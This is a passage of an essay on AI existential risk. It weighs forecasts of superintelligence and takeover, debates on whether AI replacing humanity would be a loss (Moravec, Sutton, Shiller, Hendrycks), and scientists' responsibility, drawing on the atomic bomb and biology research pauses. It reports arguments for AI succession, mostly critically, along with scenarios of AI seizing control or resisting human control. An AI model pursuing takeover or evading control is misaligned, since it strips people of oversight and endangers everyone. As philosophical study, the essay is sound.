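In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts from several groups with 18 months of events. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. When leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen within six to eighteen.

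The worst misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions each with a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd himself had given such a solution only a 7 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have had little effect on employment or economic output by now.

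Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the best result was 40.7. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. So "almost everyone" is too strong, and after 18 months of unusually fast progress, anybody who habitually predicts fast progress will look more accurate than they are.

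Individual forecasters also tend to be too sure of themselves. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, asked people for ranges they were 90 per cent confident would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half could be right. This is a reason to be suspicious of P(doom) estimates near 0 or 100 per cent.

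### From capabilities to catastrophe

Company leaders have earned more trust than superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. They see unreleased models and decide what to build next, which gives them an advantage in predicting what AI will be able to do in a year. That advantage is much smaller in predicting whether a superintelligence would turn on people, because nobody has seen one.

Todd's evidence is almost all about P(B), the chance that someone builds superintelligence, rather than P(C|B), the chance of catastrophe if someone does. Suppose a superforecaster gives superintelligence a 20 per cent chance this century and catastrophe a 2 per cent chance if it arrives, for a total of 0.4 per cent. She then realises that she expected AI to progress far too slowly, and raises P(B) to 90 per cent. Her total more than quadruples to 1.8 per cent, but that is still a small fraction of Hubinger's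 figure. To reach 10 per cent, she would also have to change her mind about whether training gives AI safe goals and whether people could stop an AI with dangerous ones, and benchmark scores and revenue forecasts don't settle either question.

Christiano's numbers can be split in the same way. According to the summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said in the November interview that superintelligence had a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if nobody slows down. If all of his roughly 10 per cent risk of takeover in that year comes from superintelligence, his numbers imply that superintelligence, once it exists, has a 30 per cent or greater chance of leading to takeover. Events will soon show whether he was right about the date, but they may provide very little evidence about the 30 per cent until it is too late to use it.

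Skill at one kind of question may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less ordinary ones. One open problem is conditional forecasting, which means predicting what would follow if some other event happened first. P(C|B) is a conditional forecast about an event with no precedent.

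## Whether the replacement of humanity by AI would be a loss

Christiano's numbers imply a 30 per cent chance of takeover, which supports pessimism only if a takeover would be bad. Most people would agree that it would be, but some AI researchers would welcome machines replacing humanity. Carlsmith's last premise, that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, therefore needs an argument as much as the other five do.

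### Three views of extinction

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the state of the world afterwards. Nearly everyone agrees that Going Extinct is bad if it involves suffering or early deaths. People disagree about whether Being Extinct is also bad.

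According to what Torres calls the equivalence view, the replacement of humanity by AI would not in itself be a loss. A catastrophe that kills everyone is the worst possible one because it has the most victims, but the last death adds no more to the harm than the one before it. Torres holds this view, with some qualifications.

Further-loss theorists think the world also loses something when nobody is left, such as happy lives, art or unfinished science. Parfit thought the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live over the next 10 million years if the population stayed constant and people lived to 100. That is about 60,000 times the number alive today, so anyone who counts those lives will regard the deaths of the living as a tiny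 part of the loss.

Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better for humanity to be extinct than to continue existing, either because human life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to the rest of nature. Most still oppose killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for instance, would accept extinction only if people chose to stop having children.

Suppose AI kills everyone within a week. Or suppose everyone freely decides not to have children, the last people die comfortably about 120 years later, and AI carries on without them.

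| View | AI kills everyone | People die out painlessly and AI carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
| Further-loss | Terrible, and far worse because of what the world loses afterwards | Bad, unless AI supplies what the world would otherwise lose |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but the result is an improvement | Good, unless AI suffers or does damage of its own |

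All three views condemn the killing. They would mostly condemn it even if everyone died instantly and painlessly, though someone who agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies might not. If people saw the end coming, they would also suffer in a way that victims of other disasters do not, because they could not take comfort in knowing that others would live on.

Those who think human extinction would be a loss beyond the suffering it caused disagree about whether painless replacement by AI would be one. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", but he was not imagining that anyone would take humanity's place. Happy machines could make up for a loss of happy lives, but they could at best have something similar to the human friendships, jokes and family celebrations that the philosopher Samuel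 Scheffler's account suggests would be lost.

Differing definitions of "humanity" can hide this disagreement. Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" for any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, including non-biological ones. Two people can therefore both say they oppose human extinction while one is working to create the species that would replace *Homo sapiens*.

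### Machines as humanity's children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, cheerfully predicted in 1988 that humanity would find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) explained that people inherit both DNA and a culture passed on through language, books and, recently, machines. Robots that learned human skills and shared human goals could continue the culture without the DNA, which would make them "the children of our minds". Moravec expected them to expand into space and leave the Earth to humans as a kind of nature preserve. Anyone who found life there pointless could join the robots by having a surgeon copy her brain into a computer, layer by layer.

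In a 1995 interview in Elon University's collection of predictions, Moravec said that robots would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But children outlive parents who would have died anyway, and humans still exist afterwards, whereas robots might replace people who would otherwise have had children of their own.

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that succession is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity how the world should be run, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said these beings might be augmented humans rather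 than separate machines, and accepted that some possible outcomes are bad.

Someone could accept all four reasons for the forecast and still be horrified by what it predicts. Sutton welcomes succession because he thinks that understanding intelligence would be a great achievement, and that designed minds would be a major new stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life. He also thinks humanity's record so far is poor. The abstract of his talk *The future of AI* urges people to embrace this new stage "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

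Patel objected that kinship is not enough reason to accept a successor, since Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton answered that people have little control over the distant future and should not feel entitled to have it go their way, but he agreed that change should be voluntary. If no one can arrange how the world is run, as Sutton assumes in his first reason, it is hard to see how anyone could make sure that eight billion people consent to their replacement.

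Others in the industry have made similar remarks. Lovely writes in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to protect human consciousness from AI "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". In October 2026 Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software.) According to Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, many readers took this to mean that machines should replace people. However, Musk did not mention in the post what would happen to people.

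Some people who want a posthuman future reject succession by AI. Torres (2026) notes in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that they want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres regards this as another route to the extinction of the biological species. But someone who hopes to survive as software has a quite different reason for optimism from someone who expects to die and be replaced by an AI.

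### Shiller's case for stepping aside

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, by the philosopher Derek Shiller, gives a more careful argument. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble human ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the ability to love. He also assumes that the builders can leave out faults that evolution gave humans, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

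Shiller adds to these assumptions the moral principle that people should accept a fairly small sacrifice if it would give later generations much better lives, even if it changes who will be born. Land, energy and materials are limited, so if people keep raising humans, they may have to forgo better artificial lives. If the resources that support one person could support ten artificial people with better lives, each human birth would prevent ten of those lives. Shiller concludes that the decent thing for humanity to do is to replace itself. He rules out force and suicide, and he does not deny that people may have a right to go on having children. Humanity would shrink over several generations, or people would raise artificial children instead of human ones.

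Shiller supports his principle by comparing it with one that most people already accept. It seems wrong to heat the planet for our own profit, even though a different climate policy would lead different couples to meet and different people to be born. The future victims could not complain that we had made them worse off, since they would not have existed under the other policy. If it is still wrong to make the future much worse for a small gain, Shiller sees no good reason to deny that we should make it much better for a small sacrifice.

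He thinks it would probably be easier to design good lives from scratch than to improve humans, whose bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. He also considers the objection that the world would be less diverse without humans. He replies that artificial minds could vary far more than human minds do, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

Shiller's claim about how much people would sacrifice is less convincing. He says that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. But many people would consider giving up all human descendants one of the greatest sacrifices anyone could ask of them, and the principle does not apply to great sacrifices. Scheffler thinks that if people knew humanity was about to end, many would lose interest in much of what now gives their lives value. A slow and voluntary ending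 might be easier to bear, though nobody knows how much easier.

Shiller accepts that a reader could treat the conclusion as a reason to reject one of the assumptions. The most important assumption is that the successors would be conscious and live good lives. He calls it very reasonable to doubt that people could ever know whether they had created a conscious machine. If the machines were not conscious, humanity would have given up its future without benefiting anyone.

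### Whether the successors would feel anything

Yudkowsky and Soares think this is roughly what would happen if anyone built superintelligence with current methods. In *Losing the Future*, a page of their book's online supplement, they imagine machines harvesting the energy of every star within ten thousand light years while "nobody and nothing is happy about this". They argue that consciousness will exist in the distant future mainly if something powerful wants it to. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, played without pleasure or pain, and they guess that a superintelligence could run a galaxy the same way. Even an AI that started out conscious might remove its consciousness if it was not useful.

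They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. They stress that this is a guess. Moravec guessed the opposite. He saw the beginnings of awareness in robots' internal models of their surroundings and expected it to develop into consciousness like ours. No accepted test can show whether even today's AI systems are conscious.

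Yudkowsky and Soares want more from the future than happiness. They would consider it a tragedy if an AI filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel maximum pleasure, because those brains would have no friendships and would never do anything new. But they don't insist that the future belong to humans. They don't much care whether our descendants have two eyes or five, and they hope for galaxies full of "entities who care about one another, having fun". Shiller hopes for something similar, so he disagrees with them much more about what AI would be like than about what would make the future good.

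### Taking humanity's side

The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave a different reason to resist replacement, which applies even if the successors would flourish. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us. Williams thought the right question to ask any humans who agreed with the aliens was which side they were on. In his view, people can favour other humans without believing that humans are important to the universe, because nothing is important to the universe. He thought "She is a human being" is already a reason to help someone, and that people understand it as one. Sutton asked Patel's audience to set aside their human perspective and consider succession from "the point of view of the universe", which Williams would have denied exists.

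Shiller groups attachment to one's species with bias towards one's own sex or race. Williams answered the comparison with racism by arguing that racists usually feel obliged to offer a further justification, such as a false claim about intelligence, while nobody asks for a further reason to care about a fellow human. That is a fair answer to the charge that favouring humans is irrational, but it would be less satisfying to a conscious machine that asked why its suffering should count for less than ours.

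### Whether new lives can make up for killing

Killing the people already here would be unacceptable even if their successors had wonderful lives. If a murderer killed a family and moved a happier one into their house, nobody would think the second family's happiness made up for the crime. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer holds that persons are not replaceable in this way, although he thinks animals without self-awareness are.

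Singer defended this with what he calls the debit view of preferences. Creating a being with a preference is like taking on a debt, and satisfying the preference only cancels it. Killing a person leaves her preferences unsatisfied, and creating somebody else does not satisfy them. Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that the debit view is untenable. The view would also imply more than most opponents of killing want, because if satisfying a preference only cancels a debt, creating a trillion contented beings adds nothing of value.

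People can object to killing without this theory, for example by holding that everyone has a right to life. An AI that killed everyone would violate that right, but the voluntary extinction that Shiller proposes would not.

### Utilitarians inside AI companies

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks moral philosophy has become a danger. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he argues that many people who work on AI are drawn to total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If an AI could get far more pleasure than a human from the same electricity, this view seems to imply that the AI should get the electricity. Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman have discussed a compromise in which such AIs receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. Hendrycks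 suspects that utilitarians would give up even the human share if they had to choose.

His argument does not require anyone to want humans to die. Suppose voters decide to keep people permanently in charge of AI. A utilitarian engineer might believe that AI would govern better and that the vote would prevent an enormous amount of future happiness. She might then release a system able to take control, accepting some risk of human extinction.

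As evidence, Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and that about 5 per cent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also describes personal connections between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has close links to utilitarianism. Dario Amodei once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's central organisations. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

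This is weak evidence about what employees believe. Critch's figures are one person's estimates, and someone who is comfortable with extinction in a philosophical discussion may still work hard to prevent it. Sharing a house or being married to someone is even weaker evidence, and Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. Effective altruists have also spent years warning about human extinction, which would be strange if they were indifferent to it.

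Other reports concern people who would hand control to AI but want humans to survive, so they should not be counted among those who would accept extinction. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports such a handover. Amodei denied in late November that he or Anthropic supports one.

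The main philosophical reply to Hendrycks is that he rejects impartial ethics because he dislikes its conclusion. Slave owners would also have disliked being told to give equal weight to everyone's wellbeing, and they would have been wrong. Hendrycks recommends a theory called Eigenism, in which a person's concern for others depends on how closely she is connected to them. This explains why parents may put their own children first, but it could also excuse caring very little about foreigners.

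Still, it is normal to reject a moral principle because it has an unacceptable consequence, and the end of humanity is plausibly one. The comparison with slavery is also imperfect, because slave owners harmed people who already existed, while declining to create a trillion happy machines leaves no one in misery. A total utilitarian would answer that the missing happiness matters just as much, but Hendrycks and many others deny this.

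Hendrycks wants the US government to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research and the companies depend less on particular employees. That would require officials to judge researchers by their moral philosophy. A rule against releasing any system that could take control without public consent would address the same danger, regardless of what its makers believed.

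### What a builder would need to know

Suppose a researcher thinks her company's AI has a 20 per cent chance of replacing humanity, and that if it does, there is a 30 per cent chance the successors will be conscious and happy. If she cares only about the total amount of wellbeing in the future, she can accept 6 of those 20 percentage points, but the other 14 are the chance of a future that is empty or miserable. Even a convinced successionist therefore has a strong reason to work on alignment, because an AI with arbitrary goals is unlikely to create good lives for anyone. If the AI would replace humanity by killing people, the full 20 per cent is a chance of mass murder, which is wrong on nearly every moral view.

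Her view of extinction also affects how long she should be willing to wait. If humanity has 10 million years ahead of it, as Sagan assumed, a fifty-year delay would use up 0.0005 per cent of that time. If she values all those years equally, the delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk of losing them by more than 0.0005 percentage points. An equivalence theorist would not count the unborn and would instead compare the risk to people alive now with the benefits they would miss by waiting. Someone who agreed with Bernard Williams might refuse to build a successor at all, however happy it would be.

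Shiller's proposal is not urgent. If people stay in control of AI, they can still decide to let it replace them in a century or two, when they may know whether it feels anything. If they lose control before then and the machines turn out to feel nothing, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

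## Whether scientists answer for the consequences of their work

If an AI took control of humanity's future, any survivors would want to know how far the people who built it were responsible. Physicists faced a similar question after the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Some felt guilty, while others denied that scientists have any special responsibility for how society uses their discoveries.

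### Duty and blame

Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent harm, and backward-looking responsibility is blame for harm that has already happened. A lifeguard has a forward-looking responsibility for everyone in the pool. If a swimmer drowns, she is also to blame if she was looking at her phone, but not if she did everything right.

A scientist can acquire a duty without having done anything wrong. Suppose a chemist sells a new solvent for ten years before anyone has reason to suspect that it causes cancer. She is not to blame for inventing the solvent, but once she sees evidence of the danger, she has to warn people. If she hides the evidence, she is to blame for later cases that a warning would have prevented.

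Causing a harm is also different from being to blame for it. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. As Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. His letter helped start the American programme, but whether he was at fault depends on what he could have known in 1939.

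### Bridgman's case for freedom

In 1947, Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had recently won the Nobel Prize, published "Scientists and Social Responsibility", an essay denying that scientists have a moral obligation to make sure society uses their discoveries well. *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (Jalloh, 2024) explains his reasons. Such an obligation would give society a right to make demands on scientists and punish those who failed to meet them, which he thought a free society did not have. Politicians could already decide which research to fund and which industries to regulate. He also thought science needed complete freedom, because in trying to understand nature "man can dare to accept no handicaps".

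Time magazine quoted a blunter version in 1948: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." But the facts about uranium were not enough to make a bomb, which also took $1.8 billion and about 500,000 workers. Bridgman contributed by measuring how uranium compounds and plutonium behave under pressure, which helped in designing the type of bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

He also did not think scientists should ignore danger. In March 1946, before the American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the possibility that a bomb could make the ocean explode. He worried that the public would turn against science if it later learned that the scientists had taken a "stupendous chance" on a weak argument. This concerned him more than an actual explosion, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men". He was right that the scientists should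 check, but protecting the people they might have killed was a much stronger reason to do so than protecting science from a public backlash.

Jalloh defends a narrower version of Bridgman's view. In chess, wanting to teach a beginner may be a good reason to make a weak move, but it is not a chess reason. Similarly, a scientist may have duties as a citizen that are not part of science. Bridgman evidently took some of his own seriously, as he signed the 1955 manifesto in which Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell urged peace in the face of hydrogen bombs. Separating these duties from science is sensible when judging whether a theory is true, because nobody should reject the evidence for nuclear fission on the grounds that bombs are terrible. But it does not help decide whether to carry out a dangerous experiment, because a scientist's other duties still apply.

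Oppenheimer, who had run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, is famous for saying that "the physicists have known sin". Yet in the same lecture, published as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), he came close to agreeing with Bridgman. He argued that no scientist can hope to judge what his research will eventually do for other people, and that his true responsibility is to "the integrity and vigor of his science". That may be true of a physicist studying cosmic rays, but not of those who knew that the work at Los Alamos was meant to produce a weapon, or of a company that has announced its intention to build AGI.

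### Douglas's reply

In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists share everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent. Reckless people knowingly create an unreasonable risk, while negligent people create one without realising it when they should have. Suppose a farmer burns the brush off a dry field and the fire spreads to his neighbour's house. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if he thought about it and decided not to care.

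Taking on a role usually adds to a person's duties, as becoming a parent does. Defence lawyers are an exception, as they need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives police and prosecutors the job of uncovering them. Douglas finds no comparable arrangement in science. She also denies that knowledge outweighs everything else, since nobody would hand over children for chemical tests, however much scientists might learn.

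Douglas thinks outsiders could take over this duty from scientists only if they followed the research at every stage and had the power to change it, because scientists make risky choices throughout a project and often meet dangers that nobody expected. Supervision this close would end the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect. Scientists therefore have to choose between accepting the duty themselves and giving up most of their independence. Douglas thinks most research should continue, though sometimes more slowly or with different methods.

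Jalloh objects that being the best person to assess a danger does not create a special duty of scientists. The person nearest to a drowning child must help because everyone has a duty to help, not because of a professional duty. This is true, but it leaves most of Douglas's argument intact, since she bases scientists' duty on what all people owe one another. Official opinion has also moved in her direction. In *Scientific freedom and social responsibility*, Douglas (2021) describes how recent statements on the duties of scientists tie the freedom to do research to social responsibility, while earlier ones set the two against each other.

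### A danger nobody saw and a danger on paper

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium atoms without knowing it. They thought they had made new, heavier elements, and other scientists discovered the mistake four years later. Neither Bridgman nor Douglas would blame Fermi for what followed from those experiments. Douglas would consider him negligent only if a reasonable physicist in his position would have foreseen the danger, and hardly anyone could have.

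By early 1939 the danger was much easier to see. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret. After news of fission became public, he asked Fermi and the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie not to publish on the subject. Fermi reluctantly agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team went ahead. Their second article, on 22 April, showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German officials met secretly to discuss fission, and the war office began a secret project.

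By Douglas's standard, the French team had to weigh this risk because Szilard had warned them. In their defence, three physicists had independently seen within about a week that a chain reaction was possible, so silence in Paris might have gained little time. But their wish to publish their own discovery gave them a reason to underestimate the danger. In Bridgman's view, they owed nobody an explanation, at least as scientists.

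In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists who had fled the Nazis, warned the British government in writing that no shelter would protect large numbers of people from an atomic bomb. They also recommended starting work on a bomb as soon as possible to deter Germany. They could not have pleaded ignorance of the danger. But recklessness requires taking an unreasonable risk, and the fear that Hitler alone might have the bomb was a serious reason to take this one.

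The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are in a similar position, because they signed the 2023 warning about extinction. If their AI caused a catastrophe, they could not claim that they had never considered the possibility, and would have to show that the risk had been justified. Hinton's work in the 1980s is harder to judge. Wiener had already published his warning, but Hinton reasonably believed that machines were decades away from surpassing people, so he had much less reason to worry than someone training a frontier model now.

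### Whether the first bomb might burn the sky

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic bomb would, in theory, be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the reaction spread, it would kill everyone. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

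The physicists checked immediately. For the fire to spread, each newly heated region of air would have to gain more energy from fusion than it lost by radiation. Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation, and further work convinced the group, including Teller, that the fire could not spread. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report, LA-602. They deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure, and still found that the losses always exceeded the gains.

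Compton is often said to have set a limit of three in a million on the chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* casts doubt on the interview, because many of Compton's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe denied that there had ever been such a probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." If Compton did set the limit, the 10 per cent risk of extinction that Hubinger attributes to AI over the next decade is more than 30,000 times higher.

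LA-602 ends by calling further work on the subject "highly desirable". Häggström finds this eerily similar to a sentence he quotes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, "further research is needed to fully characterize these risks". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates LA-602 to 1946, after the first bomb test in July 1945. The scientists who set off that bomb relied on earlier calculations. Häggström, however, tells the story as if the physicists wrote their caveat and then tested the bomb anyway, and *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* (Tallinn, 2015) places the report six months before the test.

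The check gave a reassuring answer, so it did not delay the bomb. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who now supports work on AI safety, considers it a model for AI developers and probably the first research on existential risk. Douglas cites it as a case of scientists living up to their general duties. Ord agrees that the scientists took the danger seriously, but notes that secrecy prevented any outside review and they badly wanted the bomb to work. Good physicists could also be wrong. In 1954 their successors at Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to explode with the force of 5 million tons of TNT, but it produced three times as much because they had misjudged one of its ingredients.

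Like the physicists who built the atomic bomb, AI developers work largely in private on something that could endanger everyone. The physicists could calculate whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but AI developers cannot do an equivalent calculation, because nobody has a theory that predicts what a superintelligence would want. The physicists also did not need the atmosphere to burn, and could rule that out without giving up the bomb. AI developers do not want a hostile machine either, but they want one that plans, persuades and does research better than people, and those abilities would make a hostile machine dangerous.

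### Scientists who tried to change the bomb's course

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, at one stage divided labour much as Bridgman recommended. Roosevelt gave nuclear policy to a small political committee, and the head of wartime research told the atomic scientists not to consider or suggest policy. Ord considers this a serious mistake. He argues that much of the best thinking about the bomb's political effects came from the scientists, partly because the politicians spent so little time on it.

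Szilard had more success with secrecy than with policy. He persuaded Fermi not to publish results showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists mismeasured graphite and came to depend on heavy water from a Norwegian plant, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. It is unclear how much Fermi's silence contributed to this, because Soviet scientists published an accurate measurement in a prominent journal and the Germans seem not to have noticed. AI researchers can also withhold dangerous results, but many more people could rediscover them.

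Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the work at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared a German bomb. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat resigned late that year, when he learned that Germany had abandoned its attempt. His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which was ready about seven months later, but he spent much of the rest of his life campaigning against nuclear weapons and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. An AI researcher who took a job to keep a careful company ahead of careless ones could likewise ask whether that reason still holds. She is unlikely to get as clear an answer as Rotblat did, because her company has several rivals and there is no war whose end would settle the question.

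On 11 June 1945 seven scientists in Chicago, led by James Franck, warned the government that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race more likely. They knew the bomb was nearly ready and that other countries could build their own within a few years. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before representatives of many nations. A government panel that included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton considered several kinds of demonstration but concluded that none was likely to end the war.

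Szilard and 69 colleagues tried again on 17 July, the day after the first test. They petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full terms of surrender and still refused, and to consider the danger of an arms race. The petition never reached him. According to Ord, its main effect was to encourage Groves to move against Szilard and dismiss many of the signatories. The scientists had foreseen the arms race, but by the time they spoke up, they had already given the government the bomb. AI companies keep control of the models they build, so their employees may still be able to influence how the companies use them.

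The arms race briefly made governments consider drastic measures. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected it. *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) concludes that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". This is a reason for caution about treating a politician's or an executive's call for international control of AI as a commitment.

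Some scientists refused to help with later weapons. In a letter he published in January 1947, Wiener refused to send a copy of a wartime paper to an engineer working on guided missiles. He admitted that the engineer could get it elsewhere with enough effort, so the refusal was mainly a protest. An AI researcher who regrets publishing a method has the same problem, because others can still find it. Barbour, in *Applied Science And Human Welfare*, describes a larger refusal in 1957, when eighteen leading German physicists, four of them Nobel laureates, said they would not work on anything connected with nuclear weapons. West Germany never built any, but it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to. A refusal is more likely to last when the government has also ruled out the work, which no major government has done with advanced AI.

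### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. They had no evidence this would happen, but could not rule it out. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments.

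About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The pause lasted only months for most of the work, but it led to a system of safety rules, including detailed ones the American government issued in 1976. The National Academies' *Appendix M Extract from Report On Being a Scientist* presents this episode as a good example of how scientists should act when their discoveries raise public issues.

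In 2011 two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The natural virus had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, though it rarely passed from person to person. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments and later extended it to about a year. Both teams published their results in 2012, and the work resumed in 2013 in countries that had set conditions for it. The US government stopped funding some experiments of this kind in 2014, then allowed them again in 2017 under a new review process.

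The recombinant DNA researchers at Asilomar did not need bacteria that could survive outside a laboratory, so they could use weakened strains and still do most of what they wanted. The flu researchers made a virus that spread between mammals because they wanted to know how such a virus might arise in nature. They could build safer laboratories, but they could not remove the dangerous property without abandoning the experiment. AI resembles the flu research, since a less capable model would be safer but would defeat its makers' purpose. It might come to resemble recombinant DNA research if researchers found a reliable way to build capable systems that do not resist human control.

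### Money and rivals

The biologists had little money at stake. Universities and public funders supported most recombinant DNA research in 1974, and Genentech, the first well-known company based on the technique, was not founded until 1976. A researcher who paused might lose a discovery to a competitor, but her laboratory would not go out of business. An AI company that pauses may lose customers and investors, and its employees may own shares that would fall in value.

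Restraint also becomes harder to coordinate as the number of rivals grows. Szilard had to persuade only a few laboratories to keep quiet, and he still failed with one of them. If each laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of honouring a pause, whatever the others do, two laboratories will both honour it 64 per cent of the time, but ten will all do so only about 11 per cent of the time. Secrecy becomes less reliable too. Soviet spies copied thousands of pages from the Manhattan Project, and Ord estimates that even an AI developer with security as tight as Los Alamos would lose key ideas within about two months to two years. He concludes that developers cannot wait until they have powerful AI to work on controlling it, because they would soon lose their lead.

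*Reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues that, without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later and several countries would probably have built it at about the same time. A pause in AI might similarly allow more companies to catch up. That makes the benefit of a pause less certain, but a researcher is still responsible for weighing the danger of what she builds. If her company stands to earn billions from a model, she has a further reason to distrust her own judgment of its safety, and she should want people with no stake in its release to check it.

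## Whether it is permissible to expose everyone to the risk

Häggström asks his readers to imagine riding in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to open for a ship, and the impatient driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Almost anyone would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company who releases ever more powerful models has even less excuse than the driver, because the driver at least asked the passengers first.

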